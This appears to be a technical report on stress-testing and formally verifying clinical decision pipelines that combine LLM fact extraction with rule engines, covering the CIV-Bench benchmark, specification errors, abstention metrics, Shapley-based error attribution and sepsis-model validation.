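*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* introduces CIV-Bench, a benchmark for comparing ways of finding such faults. Each of its 832 items pairs a clinical rule set with a safety property, which the rules violate in 612 items and satisfy in 220. The benchmark covers eight domains of medical and social care, including triage, drug safety and self-harm. A separate stress tier contains deliberately hard items, such as rule sets with a faulty exception hidden among many irrelevant rules.

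Some items follow a patient over several visits. One property requires that a documented social need stay open until somebody resolves it. The checker writes out the possible states after each visit, up to a fixed number of visits, and searches for a sequence of events that closes the need without resolving it. If there is none, the property is proved only for that number of visits. The checker then tries to extend the proof to any number by induction, showing that if the property has held for several visits in a row, it must hold at the next.

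The correct answers came from trying every input or every reachable state, without a solver.

| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Mean time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT | 612 | 0 | 0.003 s |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 s |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 s |

The two LLM judges read the rules and the property, gave a verdict, and supplied an example of any violation they claimed. Qwen3-8B, a small model run locally, made all its errors in the stress tier and found all 528 violations in the eight realistic domains.

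The solver's perfect score is mainly evidence that the checker translated the rules into formulas correctly. These rule sets are small enough for a program to try every input, and that method would also score 100% by definition. A solver is more useful on larger rule sets, where exhaustive testing would take too long.

#### Random tests and depth

Random testing missed 43 violations, all of them deep. Depth means the number of conditions that must coincide, the number of visits a violation spans or, in the stress tier, the amount of computation needed. The table gives the percentage of violations found.

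| Method | Depth up to 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT and GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 random tests | 100 | 56.5 | 100 | 50.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 95.2 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 78.6 |

If a random input reveals a violation with probability $p$, then $N$ independent tests find it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

When 12 yes-or-no facts must all have one particular value, $p$ is 1 in 4,096, and 1,000 random tests find the violation only 22% of the time. With six such facts, they would almost never miss it, so the number of facts doesn't explain the 56.5% detection rate at depth six. The percentages are consistent with 27 misses among 62 violations at depth six and 16 among 28 at depths ten and twelve. These counts match the misses in each tier, where random testing missed 27 realistic violations, all spanning several visits, and 16 stress-tier violations.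 The low rate at depth six is therefore probably due to the multi-visit items, because a random sequence rarely contains the right events in the right order. This would also explain why detection recovered at depth eight.

The limit of 1,000 tests was a choice. At the reported speed, running a million would take about four seconds, less time than GPT-5.5 takes to give one verdict, and might reveal many of the missed violations. But even a million tests could not prove that no violations remained.

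#### Three physicians

Three physicians checked 30 of the items, chosen to be readable for clinicians. By majority vote, they found 16 of 20 violations and raised one false alarm on the other ten items. On the same 30, random testing found 18 violations, while the solver and the LLM judge found all 20. The physicians found every violation up to depth 3, but three of four at depth 4 and one of four at depth 6. Their agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

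The physicians had to rely on clinical reasoning alone, and tracing how a dozen rules interact is closer to programming than to medicine. The sample is also small. But many hospitals might ask a doctor to review a changed rule before it goes live, and this result is a reason to add another check.

### The difference between a pass rate and a proof

Before running the comparison, the CIV-Bench team predicted that SMT would find more violations than the other methods, but GPT-5.5 tied with it. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* reports the tie and argues that SMT's advantage is the kind of evidence it provides.

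The argument is right only for cases where GPT-5.5 returns a violation and a specific patient, because a tester can run the rules on that patient and get a result as convincing as a counterexample from the solver. A verdict that the property holds gives the tester no such case to run. GPT-5.5's record of 612 out of 612 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.6% on similar items, at 95% confidence, and the rate on a hospital's own rules could be different. A solver result of "unsatisfiable" means that no input to the rule set it checked violates the property, provided that the translation into formulas is correct. A hospital could sensibly use an LLM to look for faults and a solver to confirm that none are left.

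The difference in running time matters less. GPT-5.5 would take about 82 minutes to process all 832 items one after another, while the solver would take under three seconds. An 82-minute run is tolerable for a monthly check but would be a nuisance for a team that repeats every check after each edit.

CIV-Bench supports these conclusions only for rule sets like its own, which are limited to yes-or-no facts, ordered categories and bounded whole numbers. None of the rule sets comes from a live system. Programs generated them, so many items are probably variations on a few patterns. A physician on the team wrote the safety properties. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its authors work for Waymark, an organisation that provides medical and social services to patients on Medicaid. The team has released the benchmark and code, so others can repeat the measurements.

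### Three guidelines with one error each

The CIV-Bench team also encoded parts of three published guidelines, and the solver proved the intended property for each encoding. When the team introduced one plausible transcription error into each encoding, the solver found a patient whom the error would harm.

| Guideline | Property | Error | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever in infants aged 8 to 60 days | No discharge with a high-risk marker or a positive urine test | Neutrophil count left out | A 22-day-old with a high count goes home |
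| Severe high blood pressure in pregnancy | Urgent treatment if systolic pressure is at least 160 or diastolic at least 110 | "Or" becomes "and" | A patient with only one severe reading gets no treatment |
| Acute stroke | No alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, at a pressure of 185/110 or above or with bleeding in the skull | Diastolic limit left out | A patient with a dangerous diastolic pressure gets the drug |

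These are careless programming errors, and the counterexamples are specific enough for a doctor to recognise the problem immediately. But the solver only checks the rules against the property it is given, not whether that property matches the guideline.

According to the preprint, the property in the infant example forbids discharging any infant in the age range who has a high-risk marker or a positive urine test. The guideline itself, *Evaluation and Management of Well-Appearing Febrile Infants 8 to 60 Days Old* by Pantell, Roberts and colleagues, is less strict for infants aged 29 to 60 days. If the urine test is positive but the blood markers are normal, the infant should get oral antibiotics and may stay at home under close observation. For an infant of that age with an abnormal marker, *Clinical Guideline Highlights for the Hospitalist*, a summary by Shaughnessy and Shah (2021), gives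 the advice as "may hospitalize".

This is a specification error because the solver proved a property that the guideline does not contain. The difference would be smaller if "discharge" meant sending the infant home without treatment. The error is on the cautious side, but it can still do harm. Pantell and colleagues list infections caught in hospital among the reasons to avoid unnecessary admissions.

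The guideline treats a neutrophil count above 4,000 as abnormal if the hospital also measures procalcitonin, another marker of infection, and above 5,200 if it cannot. Many American hospitals could not get procalcitonin results around the clock when the guideline appeared. The encoding has 1,696 combinations, which fits 53 ages and five yes-or-no markers ($53 \times 2^5$), with no option for "procalcitonin not available". At a hospital without the test, a 25-day-old with a count of 4,500 and otherwise normal results has no abnormal marker under the guideline, but the encoded rule would still keep the infant in hospital and the proof would still be valid.

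The same problem can arise as a guideline ages. Guidelines from the American Academy of Pediatrics expire after five years unless the Academy renews, revises or retires them. This one reached five years in August 2026, two months after the preprint appeared. A proof doesn't show when its source guideline has expired, so the hospital has to record which edition each property comes from and review the property when the edition changes.

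### Checking the specification

A solver can detect some specification errors, such as a property that is true only because it never applies. Suppose the tester declares that the INR can be at most 20 and then asks the solver to prove that every patient with an INR above 40 gets a warning. The solver will succeed because the declared range excludes such patients. To catch this, the tester first asks the solver whether any permitted patient has an INR above 40.

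Ambiguous wording is harder to detect. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had an LLM translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into a formula five times. A solver then checked whether the five formulas meant the same thing, and for 12 requirements they did not. Two of the requirements set limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200.

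The LLM then reworded the 12 ambiguous requirements until all five translations of each agreed. This shows that the new wording is clear, at least to that LLM, but the LLM may have settled on a meaning the engineers did not intend. The system, VeriMed, therefore has a person review the final wording.

A check for contradictions can miss faulty rules. Hall and Eiers replaced each requirement with a faulty version. In one, the machine did the opposite of what it should when the dialysis fluid was too cold. None of the 64 faulty sets contained a contradiction. Comparing each faulty formula with the original exposed 63 of the errors, but this requires a correct original, which a hospital writing its first set of rules does not have.

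Who writes the properties also matters. Two LLM coding assistants, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the rule code in MedDEx, the lung cancer system. Lu and colleagues compared the code with the guidelines but state that this was not independent clinical validation. If an assistant also wrote the safety properties, it could misread a guideline the same way in both the code and the property, and the solver would then prove that the incorrect rule satisfies the property. It would be better for a clinician who has not seen the code to write the properties.

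### Proved rules that receive wrong facts

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies before the user sees them. An LLM extracts sixteen facts about the user's message and the reply, and four rules use those facts to decide whether to let the reply through, add a referral or block it. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled the rules. Z3 proved seven properties of the rules, and a program tried all 393,216 valid combinations of facts.

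An LLM supplies 15 of the 16 facts, and no proof covers its answers. When the team revised the rules and reworded the LLM's questions, the share of blocked replies rose from 6% to 16% on 500 borderline prompts. At least four of seven other safety models had judged each prompt harmless. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes, so most of the rise came from the new wording. Although the rules worked as proved throughout, the new questions led the LLM to leave more facts undetermined, and the system treats an undetermined fact as the more dangerous possibility.

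The proofs also did not make the system more accurate than an LLM without them. Clinicians' labels called for no crisis alarm in 81 conversations, but the system raised an alarm in 39 of them, and the same LLM judging the replies directly did so in 23. Both missed 2 of the 13 real violations. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for users. Its advantage is that a developer can trace each blocked reply to a rule and a fact, though the trace does not show whether the fact is true.

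One of the rules requires a reply to a user in crisis to contain 988 or 911, the American emergency numbers, so it would fail in another country. For a user in Spain, it would reject a reply that gives only a Spanish helpline and accept one that gives 988.

### Which shifts a proof covers

Let $S$ be the set of all inputs that the tester declared. If the solver has proved a property for every input in $S$, then for any distribution $Q$ over $S$,

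$$P_{s\sim Q}(\text{the rules violate the property}) = 0.$$

A pass rate has no such guarantee. Suppose the faulty apixaban exemption affects 1 in 1,000 patients in a benchmark, so the rules pass on 99.9%. At a clinic that switches many patients from warfarin to apixaban, it might affect 1 in 20, and the pass rate would fall to 95%. With the corrected exemption, there are no violations in either place. The tester needs no information about the clinic's patients except that their facts are in $S$.

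The patient can still miss a necessary alert for three reasons, and the probabilities add up to a ceiling:

$$P(\text{missed alert}) \le P(\text{wrong facts}) + P(\text{facts outside } S) + P(\text{wrong specification}).$$

If the LLM misreads 3% of notes, 1% of patients take an anticoagulant that is not in the table, and the property omits an alert that another 2% need, the pipeline could miss an alert for up to 6% of patients. All three figures can rise without invalidating the proof when the pipeline moves to a new hospital, where notes may contain unfamiliar abbreviations, more patients may take an unlisted anticoagulant such as edoxaban, and clinicians may follow a revised guideline.

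The second is the easiest to control, since the pipeline can send any case with an undeclared drug or number to a pharmacist. That would not help a patient whose warfarin the LLM had overlooked, because a drug list without warfarin is still a valid input.

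## Measuring the loss and finding which component caused it

After a shift, a hospital needs to know how much worse its pipeline has become, for which patients, and whether to fix the fact extraction or the rules. The change in average accuracy is too coarse to show any of this.

### Worst-group accuracy

Suppose a pipeline is right on 95% of 900 specialists' notes and on 60% of 100 triage notes. Its average accuracy is 91.5%, which hides the poor result on triage notes. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups that the tester defined in advance:

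$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g} A_g.$$

Here it is 60%.

A group can also score low because its cases are harder. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing emergency patients who are then admitted, the study's own model had an F1 of 0.802 for the youngest patients and 0.718 for the oldest. Scores for racial groups differed by up to 0.067, which *EarlyDx* describes as close to sampling noise. The age gap is not much larger, but it is more convincing because scores fell steadily with age, and they did so in two other models as well. Part of this decline probably comes from the scoring, since older patients had more diagnoses per visit, which makes exact agreement harder. A paired stress test avoids this problem by comparing each group's scores on the original and edited versions of its own notes.

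The lowest group accuracy is unreliable when groups are small. If ten groups have 25 patients each and the pipeline is 80% accurate for every group, the lowest of the ten measured accuracies will average about 68%. *ClinicalBench* (2026), which has at most 26 patients in each demographic group, warns against drawing conclusions from its group scores.

The accuracy gap between groups can also mislead, because it shrinks when the higher-scoring group gets worse. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) gave LLMs the same clinical facts in different patients' voices. Llama 3.2 3B scored 66.8% in the reference voice and 52.4% in the others. When an LLM first rewrote each story as structured facts, the gap fell from 14 points to 5. Most of that drop came from accuracy in the other voices rising to 60.1%, but accuracy in the reference voice also fell slightly, to 65.4%. Testers should report each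 group's accuracy along with the gap.

### Error among answered cases

A pipeline that can abstain needs two scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases answered}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{cases answered wrongly}}{\text{cases answered}}.$$

Coverage in this sense is separate from knowledge coverage, the share of cases that the rules can represent, though gaps in the rules can lower both. Here are invented results for a pipeline whose rule table vetoes any output with a drug name it does not recognise:

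| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original notes | 90 | 5 | 5 | 95% | 5.3% |
| 100 shifted notes | 48 | 2 | 50 | 50% | 4.0% |

After the shift, the pipeline gives about half as many correct answers and the pharmacist has ten times as many cases to review, yet the pipeline looks safer if judged by selective risk alone. AI-MASLD was designed to detect a similar hidden collapse, in which a model seems stable because it has stopped working.

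In the extreme case, a system answers nothing and never makes an error. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-clinical system that answers only when its estimated risk is below a threshold. Each candidate threshold first has to pass a statistical test on separate cases, and if none passes, the system abstains on everything. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) calls such a result "vacuously safe" and proposes guaranteeing a minimum coverage as well as a maximum error rate. This is hard under shift. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method could certify both limits in 583 when it knew exactly how the shift changed the frequency of each kind of case, but in only 8 when it had to estimate this, as a hospital usually will.

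If an LLM gives a confidence score, a tester can vary the minimum score required to answer and plot selective risk against coverage. A rule table that either vetoes or doesn't gives only one point on this plot. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) proposes comparing such systems at matched coverage. In the invented example, the tester would have the LLM alone answer the 50 shifted notes it is most confident about. If the LLM also gets only two wrong, the vetoes select cases no better than its own confidence does.

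The tester should also check whether the pipeline abstains on the right cases. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed information from medical questions and asked human annotators whether a model should still answer. The models' abstentions had a precision of 71% and a recall of 13%, so the models answered most of the questions they should have declined. The annotators considered abstention appropriate in 78% of labelled cases, so a model that abstained at random on the same cases would have had a precision of about 78%, which is higher than the 71% observed.

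*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates abstentions that ask for more information about the patient from those that hand the case to a clinician. If a drug name is illegible, one question to the patient may be enough. A pipeline that sends every such note to a pharmacist creates more work than one that asks the patient.

### Delay and repeated drafts

In iterative validation, a shift can increase the number of drafts before it affects accuracy. Suppose each draft passes the rule check with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the pipeline abstains after four failures. The mean number of drafts is

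$$\frac{1-(1-q)^4}{q}.$$

| | $q = 0.9$ | $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of drafts | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Notes that need a fourth draft | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Abstentions | 0.01% | 6.25% |

If each draft takes ten seconds, then after the distribution shift one prescriber in eight waits 40 seconds, which the mean of 19 seconds does not show. Testers should therefore also report the slowest 5% of cases. Drafts for the same note are rarely independent. If a drug is missing from the rule table, for example, every draft that mentions it may fail. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) measured the ordinary overhead in non-clinical agents and found that letting a checker block and return their actions required 1.6 to 2.2 times as many LLM calls.

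### Paired tests and many versions of one note

In the earlier stress-test example, the answer changed from correct to wrong in 12 of the 100 pairs of notes and from wrong to correct in 8. McNemar's test uses only these 20 changes. If the edit had no effect on average accuracy, each change would be equally likely to go either way. Twenty fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time, so this result is weak evidence of a net loss.

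A confidence interval shows how large the loss could be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the difference $d_i$ within each pair:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d_i)}{n}}.$$

For the 100 pairs, the standard error of the drop is 4.5 points, compared with 5.9 if the tester treats the two versions as unrelated sets of notes. The observed drop is 4 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 13.

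The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which fails when one note yields many variants. Twenty paraphrases of a note about warfarin all share its drug names, its length and its difficulty. With $m$ variants per note and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, $n$ variants carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. If a tester makes 20 variants of each of 50 notes and $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 results are worth about 95. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled when he took the grouping into account.

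The bootstrap handles this without an estimate of $\rho$:

1. Draw 50 source notes at random from the original 50, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep each drawn note together with all its variants.
3. Calculate the drop in accuracy for this sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, resampled whole questions because each had six paraphrases. Kaplan also compared two samples from the same unchanged model, a form of the repeated-run control.

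Averaging several runs per note reduces the noise from the LLM's random choices, but only more source notes can reduce the variance that remains. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, running each note twice reduces the variance by a third, and no number of runs reduces it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because the tester would then be measuring a model that behaves differently from the one in use.

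Testing many edits also makes false findings more likely. If a tester tries 20 harmless edits and calls any result with $p < 0.05$ a failure, the chance of at least one false finding is $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$, assuming independent tests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing LLMs, corrects for this across every comparison, including those a tester might prefer to leave out of the report.

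### When no case fails

A pipeline that makes no errors on 100 notes may still have an error rate above zero. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. After 100 notes without a failure, the rate could still be about 3%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is about $4.6/n$.

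Drug researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody has yet observed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies within subgroups. If 30 of 3,000 notes are about dialysis patients, the limit for those patients is about 10%.

Variants do not count as extra cases here either. If 50 notes with 20 variants each produce no failures, the share of notes on which at least one variant fails could still be 6%. Using $3/1{,}000$ would give a limit of 0.3%, which is far too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. A tester who checks only the final alert will miss wrong facts that did not change it.

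### Correcting one component at a time

Once the tester knows the size of the drop, gold substitution helps find its cause. The tester replaces one component's output with the correct output and measures how much of the error disappears. For the invented pipeline, the tester runs every note four times, once for each combination of facts (the LLM's or the correct ones) and rules (old or corrected). The table shows accuracy in percent.

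| | LLM facts, old rules | Correct facts, old rules | LLM facts, corrected rules | Correct facts, corrected rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted notes | 94 | 98 | 96 | 100 |
| Shifted notes | 78 | 92 | 84 | 100 |

The shift lowers accuracy by 16 points, from 94% to 78%. To divide this drop between the components, the tester first calculates what each repair gains. On the shifted notes, that depends on the order:

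| Notes | Order of repair | Gain from correct facts | Gain from corrected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Facts first | 92 − 78 = 14 | 100 − 92 = 8 |
| Shifted | Rules first | 100 − 84 = 16 | 84 − 78 = 6 |
| Shifted | Average | 15 | 7 |
| Unshifted | Facts first | 98 − 94 = 4 | 100 − 98 = 2 |
| Unshifted | Rules first | 100 − 96 = 4 | 96 − 94 = 2 |
| Unshifted | Average | 4 | 2 |

These averages are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a group's earnings among its members. Extraction errors caused a loss of 15 points on the shifted notes and 4 before the shift, so the shift added 11. For the rules, the increase is $7-2=5$. The two increases account for all 16 points.

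On the shifted notes, the two repairs also interact:

$$100-92-84+78 = 2.$$

Repairing both components gains 22 points, while the separate gains of 14 and 6 add up to only 20. The extra 2 points come from notes that need both repairs. For example, a note might list a new anticoagulant under an unfamiliar brand name. Correcting only the rules does not help because the LLM misses the drug, and correcting only the facts does not help because the old table lacks it. The Shapley calculation gives each component half of these 2 points.

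If no repair makes a correct answer wrong, the interaction equals the share of notes that need both repairs minus the share that either repair alone would fix. An interaction of 2 points could therefore come from shares of 2% and 0%, or of 5% and 3%. The tester can measure each share by comparing the four outputs for each note.

A repair can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the revised guideline exempts NSAID gels, and the LLM misses that a patient on warfarin uses ibuprofen gel. The old rules then give no alert, which is correct by accident. If the LLM's error is repaired, the same rules raise a false alert.

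Extraction accounts for 11 points of the drop, but repairing it would not necessarily raise accuracy by exactly that amount. Perfect extraction alone would raise accuracy on the shifted notes by 14 points, to 92%. The shares are also uncertain in small tests. With 100 different notes in each set, rough 95% intervals would be 3 to 19 points for extraction and −1 to 11 for the rules, so the tester could not be sure that the rules contributed to the drop at all.

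The last column is 100% because the answer key in this example comes from applying the corrected rules to the correct facts. If clinicians write the answers independently, accuracy may stay below 100% even with both repairs. The remaining errors could come from the clinicians' answers, the specification, or information missing from the note.

Testing every combination of $k$ components requires $2^k$ runs. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies the same calculation to the planning, reasoning and other modules of LLM agents, replacing them in every combination. Other work, including *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), uses Shapley values to divide a loss among changes in the data. A hospital could use this to learn how much of the loss came from new drug names and how much from older patients, but not which component to repair.

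### Substitution in clinical systems

Lu and colleagues ran part of such a test on MedDEx, their treatment-planning system, using lung cancer cases. In one task the system received the patient's correct cancer stage, and in another it inferred the stage from the record. With Qwen2.5-7B on English cases, it scored 65.5 for agreement with the reference treatment plan when given the correct stage and 57.6 without it. Errors in staging therefore lowered the score by about 8 points. The rest of the shortfall could come from other facts, the rules, the LLM's writing of the plan or the reference plans.

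In their results, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.1 when it planned treatment directly from English records without the correct stage, but only 2.8 with it. Knowing the stage can hardly make a treatment plan that much worse, so the prompt or the output format probably changed too. The tester should use the same prompt for both runs and change only the stage field, which holds either the LLM's stage or the correct one.

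In another study, *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to assess the risk of bias in clinical trials, meaning flaws that could distort a trial's results. For each assessment, the LLM answered 22 detailed questions and also directly judged the risk in five areas. A program then applied the official rules to the LLM's own answers, rather than to answers known to be correct. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the program's result matched the direct judgement 87.6% of the time. A mismatch shows that the LLM did not follow the rules, but either its answers or its judgement could be wrong. Running the rules on experts' answers would help to show which was wrong.

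Huang and colleagues call the compounding of errors "catastrophic" because the same model's end-to-end consistency was only 45.1%. Multiplying its match rates for the five areas gives about 47%, so the low figure mostly reflects the requirement that all five match at once. Much of the shortfall comes from one area, which had a match rate of 58.5%.

### SymDiag

Gold substitution needs notes with known facts. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SymDiag*, try to separate translation errors from reasoning errors without them. Their system checks an LLM's step-by-step reasoning on problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, none of them clinical notes:

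1. An LLM translates the reasoning into a Prolog program. Separately, it restates each step more strictly and translates that version into a second program.
2. A component called the Self-Auditor compares the facts and constraints in the two programs. If they differ widely, or an apparent mistake disappears after a small rewrite that still fits the text, it records a translation error.
3. For steps that pass this audit, a solver checks whether the premises are consistent. As in the proofs of safety properties, it then searches for a case in which the premises are true but the step's claim is false.
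4. If a step fails, the system sends the LLM the location of the error and the evidence, such as a counterexample, and asks for a repair.

Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 examples checked by hand. Its F1 for distinguishing sound from flawed reasoning was 70.7, the highest of the methods compared. Without the Self-Auditor, the score fell substantially because the system misclassified more of its own translation errors as reasoning errors. After three rounds of feedback, the share of translations that passed had risen from 53.4% before any auditing to 81.4%, and translation errors had fallen from 20.1% to almost zero.

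These results are promising, but they do not show how accurately SymDiag identifies the source of a failure. The 240 labels record whether the reasoning was sound, not whether each failure came from the translation or the reasoning. The translation errors that almost disappeared were Prolog syntax errors, which are visible anyway. A program can also pass after three rounds of feedback because a repair turned a visible failure into a silent one.

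Two translations by the same LLM may also share a mistake. If both translations of "ibuprofen stopped in March" list ibuprofen as a current drug, they agree but are both wrong. Disagreement between translations could still be a useful warning sign on live notes, where nobody has written down the correct facts. To find out how useful, a tester could run SymDiag on notes with known facts and compare its labels with the results of gold substitution.

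### Why removing a component can mislead

In an ablation, the tester removes a component and measures the change. This takes less work than correcting the component but measures something different. Suppose the tester deletes the old rule table from the invented pipeline and lets the LLM decide about alerts from the extracted facts. If accuracy on the shifted notes stays at 78%, the rules may still matter. They may be preventing as many errors as they cause, and correcting them would still raise accuracy to 84%.

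The measured loss also depends on where the component sits in the pipeline. When Lu and colleagues removed MedDEx's stage calculator, the treatment score did not change in the task that supplied the correct stage, because nothing used the calculator's output. In another version, the LLM received all nine guidelines instead of the one selected by the rules, and the score fell by 15.7 points. When an LLM, rather than the rules, selected the guideline, the score fell by only 4.7 points. The larger fall was probably due more to the long, mostly irrelevant prompt than to losing the rules.

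Removing a veto changes coverage as well as accuracy. In the earlier example, the pipeline would answer all 100 shifted notes instead of 50, including those with unrecognised drug names. Its selective risk would almost certainly rise, but the tester would need to compare the two versions on the same number of answered cases to tell whether the veto was good at blocking wrong answers.

### Four systems to compare

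A pipeline can beat an LLM simply because it has a newer guideline. To find out whether the symbolic component itself helps, the tester needs at least four systems:

| System | How it applies the rules | What it adds to the system above |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | From memory | |
| LLM with the same knowledge in its prompt | The LLM reads the rules and applies them | The knowledge |
| LLM with tools | A program applies the rules when the LLM asks it to | Exact execution |
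| Full pipeline | A program applies the rules to every case | Execution that the LLM cannot skip or overrule |

All four should use the same LLM, cases and edition of the guideline, and have the same opportunity to abstain. The tester should run them on both the original and the shifted notes, and report accuracy as well as the drop. A system can have the smallest drop and still be less accurate than its competitor, as happened on the logic problems with swapped nouns.

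Lu and colleagues made part of this comparison with identical patient facts and correct cancer stages. The LLM chose the right treatment scenario in 38.3% of cases when it had only a list of scenarios, and in 59.5% when the prompt also contained the guideline's rules. A program that executed the rules reached 79.9%. Adding the rules to the prompt therefore accounted for about half of the total gain, and executing them in a program for the other half. Asking the LLM to reason step by step did not help (58.3%). The advantage of execution was mostly in metastatic cancer, where the program scored 86.8% and the LLM with the rules 49.1%, compared with 73.5% and 69.2% in other cases. The comparison did not include an LLM that could call the program as a tool.

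The LLMs in that study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and rules may add less to a stronger model. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guideline in 96.2% of 3,200 scenarios when its prompt contained the relevant passage. When the prompt contained the whole guideline and the model had to find the passage itself, it did so in 92.4%, which doubled the error rate. The tasks and scoring differ from those in MedDEx, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a rule engine could improve on the 96.2% by less than four points, and developers who want to show that a current pipeline needs a rule engine should test the pipeline against a current LLM with the right passage in its prompt.

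The comparison should also account for how much computation each system uses, since an LLM alone could use the same amount to answer several times and take a vote. More computation does not always help. On MedGUIDE, a multiple-choice test of guideline decisions, a single call to Qwen3-8B took 0.9 seconds and scored 68.8%. MedDEx scored 69.7% with two calls in 1.1 seconds, while MedAgents, in which several LLM agents discuss the case, scored 69.4% with about 21 calls in 152 seconds.

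## From stress-test results to use in a hospital

A stress test can predict a pipeline's errors at a hospital only for the kinds of change it covers, and only if the tester knows how common those changes are there. Patient outcomes also depend on what clinicians do with the outputs. Before anyone relies on the pipeline, the hospital can check part of the prediction by running the pipeline on live cases.

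### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression rather than an LLM, but its history shows how much a developer's performance figures can differ from a hospital's.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance level. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic's own studies had reported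 an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the pooled result from three external studies was 0.65.

Part of this gap may come from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the 2021 study says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. A hospital that compares its error rate with a forecast therefore has to define errors the same way the forecast does.

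Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
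| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the forecast was about right, but it left out much of what a hospital needs to know. Each site needed its own threshold, and about three-quarters or more of the flagged patients never developed sepsis. Epic also advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that window, and the AUROC excludes them.

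### Silent running

In silent running, the system processes live cases but clinicians don't see its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a non-LLM model predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions.

Hiding the output keeps a system from influencing the answers it is scored against. In the 2026 sepsis study, the new model's alerts were already live, and Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore prompt the orders that made it count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch to the new model, which suggests any such effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but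 the hospitals depended on the alerts.

For the invented bleeding-alert pipeline, silent running could work like this:

1. Fix the LLM version, prompt and rules, and write down the error rate that the stress test forecasts for each kind of note.
2. Run the pipeline on consecutive live notes. Save the extracted facts, alerts, abstentions and response times.
3. Have pharmacists decide which notes deserve an alert, without seeing the pipeline's output. If they review only the notes with alerts, they cannot find the missed ones.
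4. Sort the notes by kind and compare the errors with the forecast.

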